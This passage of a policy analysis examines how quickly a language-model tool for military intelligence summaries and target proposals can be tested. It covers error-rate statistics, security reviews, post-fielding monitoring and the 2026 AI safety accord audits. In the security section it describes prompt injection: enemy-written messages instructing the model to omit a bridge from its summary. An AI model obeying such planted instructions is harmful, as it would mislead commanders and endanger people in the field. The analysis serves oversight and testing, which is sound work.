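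Suppose the scorer flags 100 of the 10,000 proposals, and the analysts spend two and a half days finding that all 100 are false alarms. In the rest of a 15-day test, they read 500 randomly chosen proposals that the scorer passed and find no errors. The testers can then rule out an error rate above about 0.6 percent, a slightly higher limit than the analysts would have reached without the scorer. The automated run was still useful, because it would have exposed any common, obvious error on the first night, while the vendor had time to fix it.

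To claim more than that, the testers have to measure how well the scorer catches errors. They could give it 60 proposals that they know are wrong. If it flags all 60, they can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 95 percent of errors of those kinds, and a limit of about 0.03 percent becomes believable for those errors. They would still know little about kinds of error that the 60 proposals didn't include.

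Automated scoring also can't show whether a tired officer would notice a bad proposal. If officers catch nine out of ten bad proposals, one or two of the 15 made each month will still reach the guns. The commander needs that figure more than any score for the model alone. Testers can get it only by watching real officers review a night's proposals with some known errors mixed in.

### The other checks in the same 30 days

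*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a naval officer's paper on buying AI, reports that the military services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks. The program manager's best legitimate option is to run the model on an already authorized platform. In the Army this may not be enough, because an authorization for an office network doesn't automatically cover devices in the field. A riskier option is a conditional approval in June, with simulated attacks postponed until August.

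This tool needs those simulated attacks more than most software does because the enemy writes part of what it reads. Enemy troops who expect the division to intercept their messages could write one that instructs the model to leave a certain bridge out of its summary, which security engineers call prompt injection. Courtney found that neither the defense policy act for fiscal 2026 nor the department's manual on testing AI requires this kind of attack as a formal phase of testing a model. Security work and performance testing are done separately, so a model could do well in its operational test and still be easy to manipulate.

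The main decision in the safety review is whether the officer who reviews the model's proposals counts as a real safeguard. If the reviewers agree that the model only informs the officer's decision, the program manager can accept the risk of leaving checks unfinished under the military's safety standard. If they decide the officer is not a real safeguard, the service's top acquisition official has to accept that risk. An officer with one hour for 200 proposals has 18 seconds for each, so the reviewers should ask for the staffing plan before they decide.

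Monitoring starts once the tool is in use, and by then the eight analysts have gone back to their normal jobs. Suppose one analyst stays and checks five randomly chosen proposals a day. If an update raises the error rate to 2 percent, the analyst will take ten days on average to find a bad proposal, and the model will have made about 40 of them by then. If all eight analysts stayed, they would find one in a little over a day on average. The department's manual requires program managers to be able to detect such changes. But the monthly reports required by the January strategy focus on new capabilities, as Courtney points out, so a decline in a tool already in use may not show up in them.

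### Six predictions

The predictions below cover AI tools that affect military operations and reach their users within 30 days of a model's public release. Each prediction is that more than half of such purchases will involve a particular shortcut. An audit of ten randomly chosen purchases could refute a prediction by finding the shortcut in two or fewer, because a count that low would occur only about one time in 18 if half of all such purchases involved it. The percentages are rough judgments of how likely each prediction is to be right.

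| Likely shortcut | Past cases behind it | Confidence | What would reveal it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's tests stand in for government tests | The Chinook's engine software, cleared on its maker's opinion | Moderate (60%) | Who wrote the test cases and who scored them | Government testers scored their own cases before first use in at least eight of ten purchases |
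| The tests cover only easy conditions | The Osprey's 33 test conditions out of 103 | High (80%) | The list of planned conditions beside the list of tested ones | At least eight tested the hardest planned condition before first use |
| The security review ends after first use | Unassessed applications on the Army's new command system | Low (40%) | The dates of the simulated attack, the authorization and first use | At least eight finished the simulated attack before first use |
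| The program manager alone accepts the safety risk | No clear case, but the safety standard allows it | Even (50%) | The signature, the hazard's rating and the time allowed for human review | Someone more senior signed in at least eight |
| Monitoring has no staff or money | Three of GAO's ten AI projects didn't know whether anyone would monitor them continuously | Fairly high (70%) | A budget line, named staff and the number of outputs they check each month | At least eight had named staff and a year's funding at first use |
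| The tests cover a different version from the one in use | Missile defense tests with a substitute rocket | Fairly high (75%) | The version numbers in the test report and on the network | The versions matched, or testers had rerun the cases, in at least eight |

The prediction about easy conditions deserves the most confidence because hard test cases take the longest to prepare. Summaries of neat English reports from a past exercise are ready to use. Reports in several languages, with contradictions and deliberate deception, have to be found or written, and analysts must agree on the right answers before anyone can score the model. Different services also label their data differently, and Courtney notes that testers may have to reformat borrowed data before using it.

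The department's manual requires test data independent of the contractor's training data, but the same delay makes it tempting to rely on the vendor's own results. Vendors can be in a hurry too. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing and that the testing then took place without appropriate security checks.

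The prediction about security review is probably wrong, because the best recent evidence is against it. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). It is unclear whether the testing caused the delay, but the department didn't drop the review when the expected date passed. However, the tool was for unclassified work, and no battle depended on it.

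By September 2026, the Defense Department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and aimed to finish by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Officials described the migration as fast-tracked. For each replacement, auditors could ask whether anyone reran the old model's test cases on the new model before the switch, and how many answers changed.

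Even if all six predictions came true, that wouldn't show that the short deadline caused the skipped checks. Auditors would also need to examine ten similar purchases that had, say, six months for testing. If the same checks were skipped about as often in those purchases, a longer schedule would not fix the problem.

### Where the comparison with older software fails

AI has some advantages over the weapons in the record. The division can keep the old model on its server and switch back within minutes, which no one could do with an Osprey. A server can also run a language model 10,000 times in a night, so military testers can try every update on thousands of old cases. This might make a well-run AI program better tested than most of the programs that auditors have criticized.

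AI tools can also find bugs. Such a tool could examine the ordinary code around the language model, such as the part that controls which users can see which reports, much faster than a team of engineers could. It would not show whether the model's judgment about a launcher is right. An enemy with a similar tool can search for the same flaws in that code.

The largest advantage may be the number of people who use the same models for other work. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). If each asked one question a day, a fault that spoils one answer in 100,000 would appear about 17 times a day. No aircraft test program ever had that much use to learn from. But drafting emails with a model reveals little about how it handles intercepted radio messages, and users' complaints help the Army's testers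 only if someone collects them and passes them on.

Other differences make AI riskier to field early. Fielding early works best when users can see a failure, go back to the old system and get a quick repair. With a language model, going back and getting a repair are usually easier, but failures are harder to see, and users can't respond to a failure they haven't noticed. Suppose a patrol reports that families have moved into an empty factory, and the model leaves this out of its summary. The summary reads just as well without it. To notice the omission, the officer would have to read the original reports, which is the work the division bought the tool to avoid.

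Several systems may also use the same model. An officer who doubts a proposed target might check it against a second tool that assesses drone video. If each tool is wrong about 1 percent of targets and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same target once in 10,000. If both rely on the same model and share its mistakes, that could rise to once in 100, and the officer will take their agreement as confirmation. A bad update to the model would reach both tools on the same day.

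Finally, people tend to trust a tool that is usually right. At an error rate of 0.25 percent, an officer would see one bad proposal in 400, or one every two days. Staying alert for errors this rare is difficult, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had the same problem with a system that had worked well against missiles. A more accurate model could make the officer a weaker safeguard, so results from testing officers with an early version may not hold for a later one.

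### Proposals for testing AI faster

The simplest way to speed up the division's test is to hire more analysts. Twenty of them could score 100 trials a day and finish the 2,995 in 30 days, while eight would need 75 days. Either way, the work would total 600 analyst-days. The Army may find the money more easily than it finds 20 people who can judge a target and are free of more urgent work.

The testers could also start earlier. According to Newsday, a June 2026 executive order set up a framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before their release. If the Army's testers got the model on the same day as the government's examiners, they would have 60 days and 2,400 trials, enough to rule out an error rate of about 0.125 percent. But companies take part voluntarily, the order covers the models' dangers rather than their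 fitness for a military job, and the vendor may change the model before release.

Courtney proposes matching the length of the review to the risk. Chatbots and other office tools would get a 72-hour automated review. For tools that support a mission, such as aids for intelligence analysis, a service would have 15 days to review a model that another service had already certified. At present, one service's certification carries no formal weight with another. The review of AI for targeting or autonomous weapons would have no fixed time limit and would require a full assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use.

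The idea is sound, but managers would push against it. In the imaginary tool, the summaries belong in the 15-day group and the target proposals in the slowest one. A manager with a deadline would call the whole tool an aid for intelligence analysis so that all of it fell in the 15-day group. At 40 trials a day, 15 days of testing would support a limit no lower than 0.5 percent. The honest way to keep the date is to release the summaries on July 1 and leave the target proposals switched off until their tests are finished, just as successful companies move an unfinished feature to a later version.

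A new joint board would run these reviews. Its chair would be the head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is also responsible for getting models into use quickly. Courtney acknowledges that the board could become a bottleneck and that the services, especially the Navy's testers, would probably resist it. Courtney proposes returning the board's powers to the services if it misses its own deadlines in its first 18 months. That would discourage delay but also give the board a reason to approve models it hasn't finished checking. The board would need staff from each service's test organizations. Courtney gives no cost estimate and calls this a limitation.

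The same paper recommends compulsory attack tests for every AI purchase, automatic monitoring of fielded models, and a standard file to accompany each model, describing its training data, components, test results and license terms. The division's testers could use this file to check whether their test cases overlap with the vendor's training data. Vendors may refuse to disclose that much, and the paper predicts friction with some of them.

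The defense policy act for fiscal 2026 requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. The framework is due by June 2027, almost a year after the lead projects in the January strategy were supposed to give their first demonstrations.

### What the White House accord's audits cover

A program manager who lacks time for government tests might hope to rely on an outside audit of the vendor. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that promises such audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again,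 and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the accord's text, says the outside auditor assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The risks the article lists are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways. The article does not mention military use or the accuracy of a model in any particular job. An auditor could therefore give a vendor a clean report without learning how often its model proposes the wrong target.

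The audits could still help a military buyer indirectly. The same company controls apply to the commercial model that a military version is based on, so an auditor might find that the vendor's monitoring misses dangerous behavior. But the military version may have different training and run on a classified network that the auditor can't enter. Vendors outside the six have not promised an audit.

The timetable also limits what a buyer can use soon. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments remain voluntary, and the White House announced no way to enforce them when the companies signed the accord. Emil Michael,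 whose Pentagon office runs the board that can waive testing requirements, is a vice chair of the task force that met the companies.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to do the audits, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real, and it resembles a contractor grading its own test. Even a well-qualified auditor may struggle because, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

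Lawmakers could make the audits stronger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills and plans from the executive branch and industry. Until such rules exist and cover military use, a program manager who wants to know how often the model proposes a friendly position has to write a test for it into the contract.
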